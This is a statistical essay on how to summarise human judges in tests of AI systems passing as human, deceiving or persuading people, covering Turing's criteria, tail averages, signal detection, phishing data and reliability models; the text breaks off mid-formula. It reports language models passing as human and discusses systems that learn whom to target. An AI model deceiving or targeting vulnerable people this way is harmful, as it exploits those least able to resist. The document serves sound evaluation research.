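# How to Sum Up Human Judges Who Differ in How Easily They Are Fooled

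## What human-judged tests measure, and three ways to sum up the judges

Testing whether an AI system can pass as human in conversation, deceive people or persuade them calls for human subjects. Researchers expose people to the system and record each person's verdict or change of mind. These people are the judges, whether researchers call them interrogators, participants or targets.

Researchers usually publish one number, the average over all the judges. An average of 30% may come from judges who are all somewhat easy to fool, or from a majority who are seldom fooled and a few who nearly always are. Anyone deciding whether a system is safe to release would want to know which, but the average alone doesn't show it.

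### Turing's interrogator and Turing's jury

In the best-known test of this kind, the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and has to work out which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) forecast that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. His forecast was therefore specifically about an average judge, whom the machine would fool at least 30% of the time.

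In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes each juror as questioning a single hidden player, who might be a human or a machine. For the machine to pass, a "considerable proportion" of the jury "must be taken in by the pretence" (*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, 1952). Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes the requirement from the same broadcast that jurors "should not be expert about machines", and notes that Turing never said how many interrogators a sound test would need.

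Turing wanted ordinary people as judges, and he knew that judges differ. In a 1948 report he wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent and another not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, infers that this is why Turing distrusted experts, who would explain away whatever the machine did. Gonçalves adds that success with ordinary judges would mark a change in how the public thinks about machines. A lay judge also makes the game somewhat easier for the machine, which *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) interprets as a lighthearted challenge to critics who thought human superiority unassailable.

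The two statements describe different statistics. "An average interrogator" could mean a typical person or the average over many people, and Turing did imagine using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. The 1952 wording is about how many jurors the machine fools. Turing also asked whether interrogators would "decide wrongly as often" with a machine as when they try to tell a man from a woman, which makes human performance the standard. According to Proudfoot, there is still considerable debate over how to score the game.

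### One data point in each kind of test

In a two-party test of passing as human, the judge talks to one hidden partner, and the data point is the judge's verdict of "human" or "machine". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analysed 4,730 such games from a public website. Judges said "human" in 49.7% of games against the best-performing version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and in 66% of games against real people.

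In the three-party test, which follows Turing's 1950 layout, the judge talks to two partners at once, knows that exactly one is human, and picks which one, so each data point is a choice between the two. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge play four rounds of up to five minutes. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the real human 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Judges who choose the machine far more often than that are responding to some real difference between the partners, but they mistake it for a sign that the machine is the human.

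Passing as human is a special case of deception. Jones and Bergen treat it as leading people to believe falsely that the model is a real person. In other deception tests, a judge reads or hears a statement and says whether it is true or a lie. Each data point is one verdict on one statement, and the fooling rate is the share of lies that the judge takes for truth.

A persuasion test can measure a machine's effect on people without asking them to judge the machine. Participants talk with the machine or read what it wrote, then report a belief (for example, on a scale from 0 to 100) or make a choice that researchers can observe, such as whether to donate money. Researchers measure the same belief or behavior in a second group that had no exposure to the machine. Each data point is one person's response, and the persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' averages.

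### Mean, worst case and most vulnerable group

Suppose a machine faces two panels of ten judges and tries to fool each judge the same large number of times. In panel A it fools every judge in 30% of trials. In panel B it fools eight judges in 20% of trials and the other two in 70%. The mean fooling rate is 30% in both panels, since (8 × 20 + 2 × 70) / 10 = 30 for panel B.

For some purposes the panels are equivalent. If somebody draws a judge at random from either panel and runs one more trial, the machine has a 30% chance of success. The *mean* is the right summary for predicting that trial, but other summaries differ between the panels.

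| Summary of the fooling rates | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all ten judges | 30% | 30% |
| Most easily fooled judge | 30% | 70% |
| Average of the worst fifth (two judges) | 30% | 70% |
| Average of the worst half (five judges) | 30% | 40% |
| Judge with the lowest fooling rate | 30% | 20% |

The *worst case* is the result for the single judge who does worst, and what "worst" means depends on the claim. If the worry is that the machine will fool somebody, the worst case is the most easily fooled judge. If a developer claims that nobody can tell the machine from a human, it is the most discerning judge, because one good judge is enough to refute the claim. Either way, the result depends on one person and tends to become more extreme as the panel grows, because a thousand people will usually include somebody easier to fool than anyone in a group of ten.

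The *tail average*, the mean fooling rate among a stated share of the most easily fooled judges, is less fragile. With a share of one fifth, it is 30% in panel A and 70% in panel B. The share has to appear next to the figure because it greatly affects the result. In panel B, the tail average at one tenth is the fooling rate of the single most easily fooled judge. At one half it is 40%, and at the whole panel it equals the panel's mean.

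The *subgroup rate* is the mean fooling rate among people who share a recorded trait, such as age or country. Suppose four of the judges in panel B are over 65, and that the two easily fooled judges are among them. The rate for the over-65s is then 45%, against 20% for everybody else. But suppose the researchers had recorded only which of two cities each judge lived in, with five judges in each city and one of the easily fooled pair in each. Both cities would come out at 30%, and panel B would look exactly like panel A. So a reader can learn from a subgroup rate who is vulnerable, provided that the researchers recorded the right trait. From a tail average the reader learns how badly the most vulnerable judges fare, but not who they are. (Which figure to prefer depends on how an attacker would choose targets, a matter for the next section.)

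Turing's wordings give different results on panel B. Its ten judges are right 70% of the time on average, so the machine just meets the 1950 forecast. But the typical judge in panel B is right 80% of the time, and by that measure the machine falls short. Under the 1952 jury wording, if "taken in" means wrong more often than right, the machine takes in nobody in panel A and two of the ten judges in panel B. Turing did not say whether two in ten is a considerable proportion.

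These summaries also require different data. One trial per judge is enough for a mean or a subgroup rate. Researchers have to test the same judge repeatedly to find a worst case or a tail average, because a person who has played once has a fooling rate of either 0% or 100%. Jones and Bergen report that 47% of participants in the GPT-4 experiment played a single game. In the three-party experiment, every interrogator played four rounds, but Jones and Bergen drew the AI partner from a different group each time, so nobody met the GPT-4.5 persona more than once. The 73% is therefore equally compatible with a machine that fools every judge 73% of the time and one that always fools 73% of judges and never fools the rest.

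Repeated trials have their own problems. Even with several trials each, chance alone will make some judges look more gullible than they are. Judges also learn with practice. Jones and Bergen found that accuracy rose with the number of games played. One of their weaker GPT-4 prompts passed as human in 31% of all its games but in 43% of the games that were an interrogator's first, though the second figure is rough because it comes from only 87 games. Still, an average over trials gives frequent players more weight than an average over people does, and frequent players may well be harder to fool.

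### Sensitivity and response bias

A fooling rate covers only half of what a judge does. The other half is how the judge treats real humans.

Suppose two judges, Ruth and Tom, each call 70% of machines "human", so their fooling rates are identical. Ruth also calls 70% of humans "human", while Tom calls 95% of humans "human". Only Tom's verdicts carry any information about who is human and who is a machine.

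Psychologists separate the two things with signal detection theory. In this setting a hit is a human whom the judge calls human, and a false alarm is a machine that the judge calls human, so the false-alarm rate is the fooling rate. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The values needed here are z(0.70) ≈ 0.52 and z(0.95) ≈ 1.64. Ruth's d′ is 0.52 − 0.52 = 0. Tom's is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1.

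The formula is based on the idea that every conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the partner seemed. Impressions of machines scatter around one value and impressions of humans around a higher one, and d′ is the distance between those two values in standard deviations. The judge says "human" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. The position of the cut-off is the judge's response bias, a general leaning towards one answer whether the partner is a human or a machine.

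Tom's problem is mostly his cut-off. If he moved it to halfway between the two centres, the machine would fool him about 29% of the time instead of 70%, but he would also wrongly doubt about 29% of real humans. Ruth can't improve by moving hers, because with equal numbers of machines and humans, she would wrongly accuse, on average, one more human for every extra machine she caught. A warning to be more careful might therefore help Tom a good deal but would do little for Ruth.

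Judges can also be biased towards answering "machine". According to Proudfoot, Turing worried in 1952 that jurors might say "machine" every time "without proper consideration", to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Such a juror would have a fooling rate of zero but no ability to tell machines from humans. The judge with the lowest fooling rate is therefore not necessarily the most discerning, and a claim that nobody can tell the difference should be tested against the judge with the highest d′. Jones and Bergen saw a general bias towards "AI" verdicts in their GPT-4 experiment, and suggested that participants assumed few humans were online or strongly disliked being deceived.

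Their results also show how misleading a fooling rate can be without the rate at which real humans pass. The machine passed in 49.7% of games, about the rate expected if interrogators were tossing coins, but coin tossing would also have passed real humans about half the time, and they passed 66% of the time. Those two rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is low but not zero. This d′ describes the pooled verdicts, not any one interrogator. The three-party test removes the leaning towards "human" or "machine" by design, since the judge has to give each verdict exactly once.

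### Being persuaded and being fooled

Persuasion studies do not fit this scheme well, because each participant usually takes part only once, either with the exposure or without it. If the persuasion effect is 6 points on a 100-point scale, everybody could have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten could have moved by 60 while the others did not move. These are panels A and B again, except that researchers cannot read off the individual rates, because they do not observe what an exposed participant would have believed without the exposure. The spread of answers provides some evidence, since it should be wider if a tenth of people moved by 60 points. Asking people before and after the exposure also helps, although answers drift for other reasons. Researchers can still compute a persuasion effect for a subgroup by comparing its exposed members with its unexposed ones. A tail average is much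 harder to get, because they do not know who belongs in the tail.

A large persuasion effect does not by itself show that people are gullible, because people can change their minds without being fooled. Someone might drop a mistaken belief about a medicine after seeing good evidence, for example. On a question of taste or political priority, there may be no false belief to acquire. A judge can also mistake a chatbot for a human without changing any other opinion.

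To measure fooling in a persuasion experiment, researchers have to argue for claims they know are false and count how many people adopt them, with a comparison group to show how many would have endorsed the claims anyway. To measure sensitivity as well, they must also argue for true claims. A participant who is persuaded of 70% of the false claims and 70% of the true ones is like Ruth, and doesn't distinguish between them. A participant who is persuaded of 70% of the false claims and 95% of the true ones is like Tom. The two would look the same in an experiment with only false claims.

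## Which summary answers which question

The two ten-judge panels described above share a mean fooling rate of 30%. In panel A the machine fools every judge in 30% of trials, and in panel B it fools eight judges in 20% and the other two in 70%. Whether this difference matters depends on how people will encounter the machine outside the laboratory. It might talk to everybody once, to one person many times, or only to people a fraudster has picked out. For some of these uses the two panels' results are equally worrying, and for others panel B's are worse. In one respect, panel B's results look slightly better.

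### Totals, and populations that differ from the panel

The mean is enough to estimate how many people the machine will fool in total. Suppose a company shows the machine to a million people, once each. The expected number fooled is the sum of their individual fooling rates, which is a million times the mean. That comes to 300,000 whichever of the two panels the public resembles.

But the public may not resemble the panel. Suppose 40% of the machine's eventual users are like the two easily fooled judges, instead of 20%. Panel B's mean then rises to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%, and the same machine fools 400,000 people. Panel A's mean stays at 30% for any mix of its judges, because they are all alike. So spread can matter even to somebody who cares only about totals. To reweight a mean this way, an analyst needs each group's rate and its size in the target population, and a published average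 doesn't include either.

### Attackers who choose their targets

A fraudster who knew every judge's fooling rate would target the most easily fooled one, and would succeed 30% of the time in panel A and 70% in panel B. Few attackers know that much. In the earlier example, where both easily fooled judges were among panel B's four over-65s, an attacker who knew only the judges' ages would succeed 45% of the time. One who knew only which of the two cities each judge lived in would do no better than by choosing at random.

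The right figure for a targeted attack therefore lies between the mean and the worst case, depending on what the attacker knows. A subgroup rate is the right summary if the attacker can see the trait that defines the subgroup. The attacker may use a trait the researchers didn't record. For example, the researchers may have asked about age, while the attacker reads obituaries to find the recently bereaved. A system that learns from past conversations whom to target would push the figure towards 70%.

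### When one success is enough

Sometimes the attacker doesn't mind whom the machine fools. In an office where any employee's password opens the whole network, one success is enough. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everybody's total effort from "weakest link" systems, whose reliability depends on the smallest effort. The office is close to a weakest-link system, except that its weakest member will sometimes resist and a stronger one will sometimes give in. All the fooling rates therefore enter the calculation. If the machine makes one independent try on each judge, then

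P(at least one success) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fooling rate of judge i, so 1 − pᵢ is the chance that judge i resists, and ∏ means multiplying over all the judges.

For a given mean, spread always raises this probability. Two judges with fooling rates of 30% both resist with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If their rates are 10% and 50% instead, the mean is still 30% but the probability that both resist falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The general result follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that the product of n non-negative numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. For the chances of resisting, this gives

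∏(1 − pᵢ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

where p̄ is the mean fooling rate. So among all groups with the same mean, a group of identical judges is the hardest to break into.

The effect is small with all ten judges (97.2% for panel A and 98.5% for panel B) because ten tries nearly always produce a success. It is larger with five judges. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% for five judges from panel A, and 1 − 0.8⁴ × 0.3 = 88% for five from panel B if exactly one of them is easily fooled.

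This extra risk disappears if the attacker draws five strangers independently from a large population with panel B's mix. The office group was certain to contain an easily fooled member, but five random strangers will include none about a third of the time. Each draw has a 30% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 83%, as in panel A. The mean is therefore the only summary needed for attacks on random strangers.

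### Several tries on the same person

A chatbot that talks to the same user every day gets many chances, and here spread works in the opposite direction. If each person has a fixed fooling rate p and the tries are independent, the share of people whom the machine fools at least once in k tries is

1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

where E is the average over people. Evaluators of AI systems use the same formula, under the name pass@k, for the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it in this form.

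With five tries, the share of judges fooled at least once is 83% in panel A. In panel B it is 67% for the eight resistant judges and 99.8% for the other two, which averages to 74%. Panel B's share is lower because many of the machine's successes there are repeat successes with the same two people. The chance that a judge is never fooled in k tries, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average over judges who differ is higher than its value at their mean p.

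| At least one success in five tries | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| One try on each of five particular judges (in B, one is easily fooled) | 83% | 88% |
| One try on each of five people drawn independently | 83% | 83% |
| Five tries on one person drawn at random | 83% | 74% |

Five tries on each of the ten judges produce 15 successes on average in either panel, even though a lower share of judges is ever fooled in panel B. Each judge in panel A accounts for an average of 1.5 successes, while the two easily fooled judges in panel B together account for seven, or 47% of the total.

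The difference can persist over many tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this for AI systems attempting benchmark problems. The chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but if enough problems have success rates very close to zero, the failure rate over the whole benchmark falls more slowly, as a power law. The same mathematics would apply to a population with enough people who are very hard to fool.

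Company tests with fake phishing emails provide real data on repeated attempts to fool the same people. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain and colleagues (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one company, who each received eight such emails over 15 months and together clicked on 5.67% of them. If all employees had been equally likely to click, about 37% would have clicked at least once. Only 32% did, which suggests that some were more likely to click than others. The experiment itself created some of this difference, since the third of employees who saw no warnings on the emails made 3,964 of the 6,680 clicks. But that alone would lower the expected share only to about 35%.

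The clicks were also concentrated. A tenth of the employees clicked more than once, and they made about half of all the clicks. Chance alone would have produced some of this, because among identical employees about 7% would have clicked more than once and made a third of the clicks. (Telling real differences from chance is harder when there are fewer judges and fewer trials.)

A single round of testing can greatly understate how many people a persistent attacker will fool. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report that 9.7% of employees at a large US healthcare organization clicked in the first month of simulated phishing, and that 56% of the 19,789 employees had clicked at least once after eight months. Click rates also differed widely between emails, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8%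 on one about vacation policy. An attacker with several tries can change the approach as well as repeat it, so treating each person's fooling rate as fixed is a simplification.

### The most easily fooled judge and the most discerning one

If the claim is that a machine could harm somebody, the worst case is the most easily fooled judge; if the claim is that nobody can tell it from a human, the worst case is the judge with the highest sensitivity (d′). The mean is a particularly poor guide to indistinguishability. Suppose that in a three-party test five judges always pick the human and the other five always pick the machine. The machine wins 50% of games, the same rate expected if everybody were guessing, even though all ten judges can tell the two partners apart and half of them have the labels reversed.

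How much a discerning judge matters for safety depends on whether that judge can protect other people. A moderator who recognizes machine-written posts can remove them for a whole forum, but on a private phone call, even the best judge in the country can't help the person who answered. So a developer who shows that experts can still detect a system has refuted a claim of indistinguishability, but hasn't shown that the system is safe for the public. Researchers who write about Turing-style tests disagree about whether experts should serve as interrogators.

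It is much harder to show that a machine cannot fool anyone than to show that it can fool someone. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that after zero successes the standard estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, although the true probability may be higher. A machine that fools a particular judge 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row with that judge.

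### The tail average and the worst subpopulation

The tail average lies between the mean and the worst case. Let P be the fooling rate of a judge drawn at random, and α the share of judges in the tail. The tail average is then

CVaR_α(P) = min over η of { η + E[max(P − η, 0)] / α }

CVaR stands for *conditional value at risk*, a term from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. In the formula, η is a trial cut-off. The formula takes the amount by which judges exceed η, averaged over the whole panel, divides it by α, and adds η. CVaR is the smallest total that any cut-off gives. For the worst half of panel B (α = 0.5), a cut-off of 20% gives the smallest total. Two judges in ten exceed it by 50 points, which averages 10 points over the panel, so CVaR is 20 + 10/0.5 = 40%.

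"Average the worst judges" is ambiguous when the share does not correspond to a whole number of judges. The worst quarter of panel B is two and a half judges. Averaging everybody strictly above the cut-off of 20% gives 70%, and averaging everybody at or above it gives 30%, the mean of the whole panel. The formula gives 60% because it counts the two easily fooled judges fully and one resistant judge at half weight. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the competing definitions for distributions with jumps like this one and identified one that is "coherent" for any distribution. This means that it obeys a set of consistency rules, such as that the risk of two portfolios together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

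The tail average can also be understood as a worst case over subpopulations, which helps when nobody knows who will end up using a system. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the people in a study. They show that the worst average effect among these subpopulations is a tail average, because the worst subpopulation consists of the people with the worst effects.

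The tail average at α is the highest mean fooling rate the machine could have in any population where no kind of person is more than 1/α times as common as on the panel. If the easily fooled make up 20% of the panel but 40% of users, they are twice as common among users, so α = 1/2. The tail average at α = 1/2 is 40%, the same as the reweighted mean.

Jeong and Namkoong applied the method to US survey data from 2009 on whether enrolling in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, made people more likely to visit a doctor. The average effect was positive and statistically significant, but the effect in the worst subpopulation comprising 80% of the sample was not significant. Over the next decade, the groups with larger effects became a smaller part of the population, and the average effect also stopped being significant. Their other example, which is closer to persuasion,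 was a survey experiment with 20,783 respondents. Americans were more likely to think that the government was spending too much when the question said "welfare" than when it said "assistance to the poor". That effect remained significant even in the worst subpopulation comprising 20% of the sample, so it did not depend on a few suggestible people.

Both examples use averages for people with given recorded traits, since nobody can observe one person's response both with and without the exposure. Kallus (2022) proves in *Treatment Effect Risk* that a tail average calculated from such group averages can understate the tail average of individual harms but never overstate it, because people who do badly may share a group with people who do well. Kallus's example is a hypothetical change to job counselling in France, from private agencies to a public one. The change raised the share of people back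 in work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points on average, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But Kallus also found a subpopulation of about 56% for whom the average effect was negative, at 90% confidence. Kallus found no significant risk when the analysis used only four traits (age, dropping out of high school, African origin and living in the Paris region).

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can also put limits on how many people an exposure harms. Suppose that 30% of a comparison group endorse a false claim and 36% do so after talking with a machine. The machine may have persuaded 6% of people and dissuaded nobody, or it may have persuaded as many as 36% and dissuaded all of the 30% who would otherwise have endorsed the claim. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the narrowest limits that the data allow and shows that recording more about each participant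 can narrow them. An exposure can harm people even when its average effect is zero. For example, if each person's responses with and without the machine were two independent coin flips, the machine would make a quarter of people worse off. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) separates harm that an intervention does directly from harm that it does through some intermediate change.

A poor choice of the share α can make the tail average uninformative. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if the share of cases that can fail at all is smaller than α, the tail average is just the mean divided by α. Suppose a machine can fool only one judge in ten, and fools that judge half of the time. The mean is 5%, so the tail average at one fifth is 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%. It would also be 25% if the machine could fool two judges in ten, each a quarter of the time.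 A smaller share would distinguish these two panels, but Jeong and Namkoong show that smaller shares need larger samples. They suggest calculating the tail average for a range of shares.

An analyst can also fix the level of harm instead of the share of people. Lambros and Melo (2025), in *Welfare at Risk*, extend Kallus's approach to put an upper bound on the share of a population whose losses exceed a chosen threshold. The equivalent for judges would be the share whom the machine fools more than, say, half of the time, which is close to the criterion in Turing's 1952 jury wording.

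### Whether harm to some people should count for more

These calculations don't determine how much it matters that harm falls on a few people. Five rounds produce 15 deceptions with either panel A or panel B, so somebody choosing between the two machines has to decide whether it is worse for two people to suffer seven of them.

For utilitarians, only the sum of benefits and harms matters. The economist John Harsanyi defended this view on grounds of impartiality, arguing that people choosing the rules of their society would want the best average if they had an equal chance of turning out to be any member of it. The main objection is that the sum takes no account of who bears the harm. Utilitarians can partly answer this, because equal numbers of deceptions can do unequal harm. Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and a seventh fraud may ruin somebody whom the first only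 annoyed. A proper sum of harms already includes both differences.

The remaining disagreement is about harms of equal size. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Nagel thinks helping the worse-off child is still more urgent, although other considerations may outweigh this.

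Parfit separates two reasons for agreeing with Nagel. A person may think inequality is bad in itself, or may think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Making the eight resistant judges in panel B as gullible as the other two would make the panel equal without helping anyone. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to call this an improvement in one respect, while someone who gives priority to the worse off can simply call it worse.

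The tail average is an extreme form of priority, since it gives equal weight to everyone in the tail and none to anyone else. It depends on how people rank against one another, as does the view Buchak defends in *Relative Priority*. For Buchak, the good of the relatively worse off counts for more because they are relatively worse off, but everyone's good still counts. A report could do something similar by averaging the mean and the tail average at one fifth, which gives 30% for panel A and 50% for panel B.

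It is unclear why they should be weighted equally. Parfit admits that people who value both equality and total benefit "have no principled way to assess their relative importance", and the weight on priority seems just as hard to justify. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defends the principle that benefits matter more to people who are worse off, but argues that the full theory fails. Philosophers also use "worse off" to mean people whose lives are going worse, and the most easily fooled judges may not be those people. A rich and overconfident investor, for example, might have a very high fooling rate.

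Maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. John Rawls argued for it by imagining people who choose the basic institutions of their society without knowing their own place in it, or even the probability of each place. By this principle, the better of two machines is the one that fools its most easily fooled judge less often. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that the principle leads to absurd decisions. Here, for example, maximin favors a machine that fools all ten judges 69% of the time over the machine in panel B, even though the first would deceive 6.9 people per round on average and the second only three. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men were modelling different moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake about decision theory, in which case no calculation about judges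 can decide between them.

Protecting the people who do worst can also substantially lower the average, and may not help all of them. In a simulation in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), a policy that maximized the average welfare of the worst-off quarter lowered mean welfare from 2.73 to 2.18. It did nothing for roughly the worst-off 9%, whom the treatment could not help under any policy.

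Another problem with maximin arises when it is applied to a test panel, because larger panels are more likely to include someone who is very easily fooled. Suppose that a fifth of a large population have a fooling rate of 70% and the rest have a rate of 20%. The expected rate for the most easily fooled judge is 30% on a panel of one, 44% on a panel of three and 65% on a panel of ten. If one person in 100,000 will believe almost anything, nearly every machine will have a worst case close to 100% on a large enough panel, and the result will no longer distinguish dangerous machines from harmless ones. A developer could also improve the result by testing fewer people.

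## Separating real differences between judges from chance

A worst case or a tail average depends on each judge's own fooling rate, which researchers can only estimate, often from so few trials that luck has a large influence. Suppose 100 identical judges take four trials each, and the machine has a 30% chance of fooling any of them in any trial, as in panel A. The chance that it fools a given judge at least three times is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or 8.4%, so about eight judges will appear to have fooling rates of 75% or more. The chance that it fools a given judge all four times is only 0.8%, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 is 56%. The raw worst case would then be a fooling rate of 100%, although every judge's true rate is 30%.

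Tail averages have the same problem. Suppose researchers give four trials to each of 100 judges like those in panel A, and to each of 100 judges with panel B's mix (20 with a fooling rate of 70% and 80 with a rate of 20%). They then pick the 20 judges in each group whom the machine fooled most often, breaking ties at random.

| Expected average fooling rate | Judges like panel A | Judges like panel B |
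|---|---|---|
| True tail average at one fifth | 30% | 70% |
| The 20 selected judges, in the four trials used to select them | 61% | 75% |
| The same 20 judges, in fresh trials | 30% | 56% |

The raw figures make the two groups look much more alike than they are. Fresh trials correct the figure for panel A, but they give a figure that is too low for panel B, because only about 14 of the 20 selected judges are easily fooled. The others are resistant judges who had bad luck.

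### Reliability

Let pᵢ be the true fooling rate of judge i, and let each judge take t independent trials. The variance of the observed rates then has two parts:

Var(observed rates) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / t

Var(p) is the true variance between judges. E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single yes-or-no trial, averaged over the judges. Dividing it by t gives the binomial noise in a judge's observed rate. In panel B, eight judges are 10 points below the mean and two are 40 points above it, so the true variance is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. The average single-trial variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.17.

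*Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that is real:

reliability = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / t)

Reliability is also the expected correlation between two separate sets of t trials with the same judges. For panel B, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.17/4), or about 0.48, with four trials per judge, and 0.82 with twenty. It takes 17 trials per judge to reach 0.8 and 39 to reach 0.9. Panel A's reliability is zero for any number of trials because its judges do not differ. With four trials each, however, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. For panel B, the standard deviation would be 29 points for the observed rates, compared with 20 for the true rates.

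Researchers can estimate the true variance in judges' fooling rates by subtracting the binomial noise from the observed variance. The psychologists Bond and DePaulo used a similar subtraction to correct their estimates of how much people differ at detecting lies. Low reliability also makes the causes of gullibility harder to detect. If a trait correlates 0.5 with judges' true fooling rates, and the observed rates have a reliability of 0.48, the trait's expected correlation with the observed rates is 0.5 × √0.48, or about 0.35.

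Two trials per judge are enough to estimate the variance if there are many judges. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the rest land one of each, nearly all of them must be fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. Similarly, the machine would fool 9% of identical judges twice (0.3²), but with panel B's mix it would fool 13% twice (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7²). The difference, 0.04, is the variance in the judges' true chances of being fooled.

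Two trials per judge do not show the shape of the distribution, however. If half of the judges have a rate of 10% and half have a rate of 50%, the mean is again 30%, and the machine again fools 13% of judges twice. With two trials each, no number of judges would distinguish this population from panel B's mix, although the tail average at one fifth is 50% for this population and 70% for panel B's mix. A third trial would help a little, since the machine would fool 6.3% of these judges all three times, against 7.5% with panel B's mix.

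Tian and colleagues prove that t trials per judge carry no information beyond the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. With enough judges, their method recovers the distribution with an error proportional to 1/t, the best possible, while the error of the raw rates shrinks only as 1/√t. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) study the simpler method of choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. They show that it does about as well as any method can when there are far more judges than trials per judge.

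### Models of judges and stimuli

The subtraction treats all trials as equally difficult, but some lies, like some phishing emails, are more convincing than others. A mixed-effects logistic model handles both kinds of difference at once. If πᵢⱼ is the chance that stimulus j fools judge i, the model is

log(πᵢⱼ / (1 − πᵢⱼ)) = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. On the right, μ is the log-odds for an average judge and an average stimulus, uᵢ is the judge's gullibility, and vⱼ is how convincing the stimulus is. A μ of −0.85 corresponds to a fooling rate of 30%. For an average stimulus, a judge with uᵢ = 1 then has a rate of 54%, and one with uᵢ = −1 has 14%. If the stimulus also has vⱼ = 1, the more gullible judge's rate rises to 76%.

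The model treats the judges' effects, uᵢ, as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the stimuli's effects as draws from another. Software estimates μ and the two standard deviations from all the verdicts together. The standard deviation of the uᵢ measures how much judges really differ. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) applies a simpler model of this kind, with a random effect for each participant, to repeated decisions about whether to turn off a circuit.

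Researchers have to show the same stimuli to several judges to separate differences between judges from differences between speakers. Suppose each judge hears four statements from a single speaker, and no two judges hear the same speaker. If half of the speakers fool everybody 10% of the time and the other half fool everybody 50% of the time, the results will look exactly like those from a population where half of the judges are fooled 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, even though the judges are identical.

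Researchers who also include real humans or true statements can give each judge their own response bias and sensitivity in the model. If they use a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the sensitivity is the judge's d′.

The beta-binomial model leaves out the stimuli and describes only how fooling rates vary between judges. It assumes the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *bayes4psy* (2019), a software package for psychologists, describes the distribution by its mean, here m, and a number τ that is larger when people are more alike. The variance is m(1 − m)/(τ + 1), so panel B's mean and variance give τ = 4.25. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (2016) notes that lack of software long kept most experimenters from using the model, but that several packages now include it.

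The same model applies to laboratories that test samples for a contaminant and report yes or no. *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) uses it to calculate repeatability, the variation within a laboratory, and reproducibility, which also includes the variation between laboratories. For a single trial in panel B, the repeatability variance is 0.17 and the reproducibility variance is 0.21.

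With either model, researchers can improve their estimate for an individual judge by using everybody else's results. In the beta-binomial model, the best estimate for a judge whom the machine fooled x times in t trials is

(mτ + x) / (τ + t)

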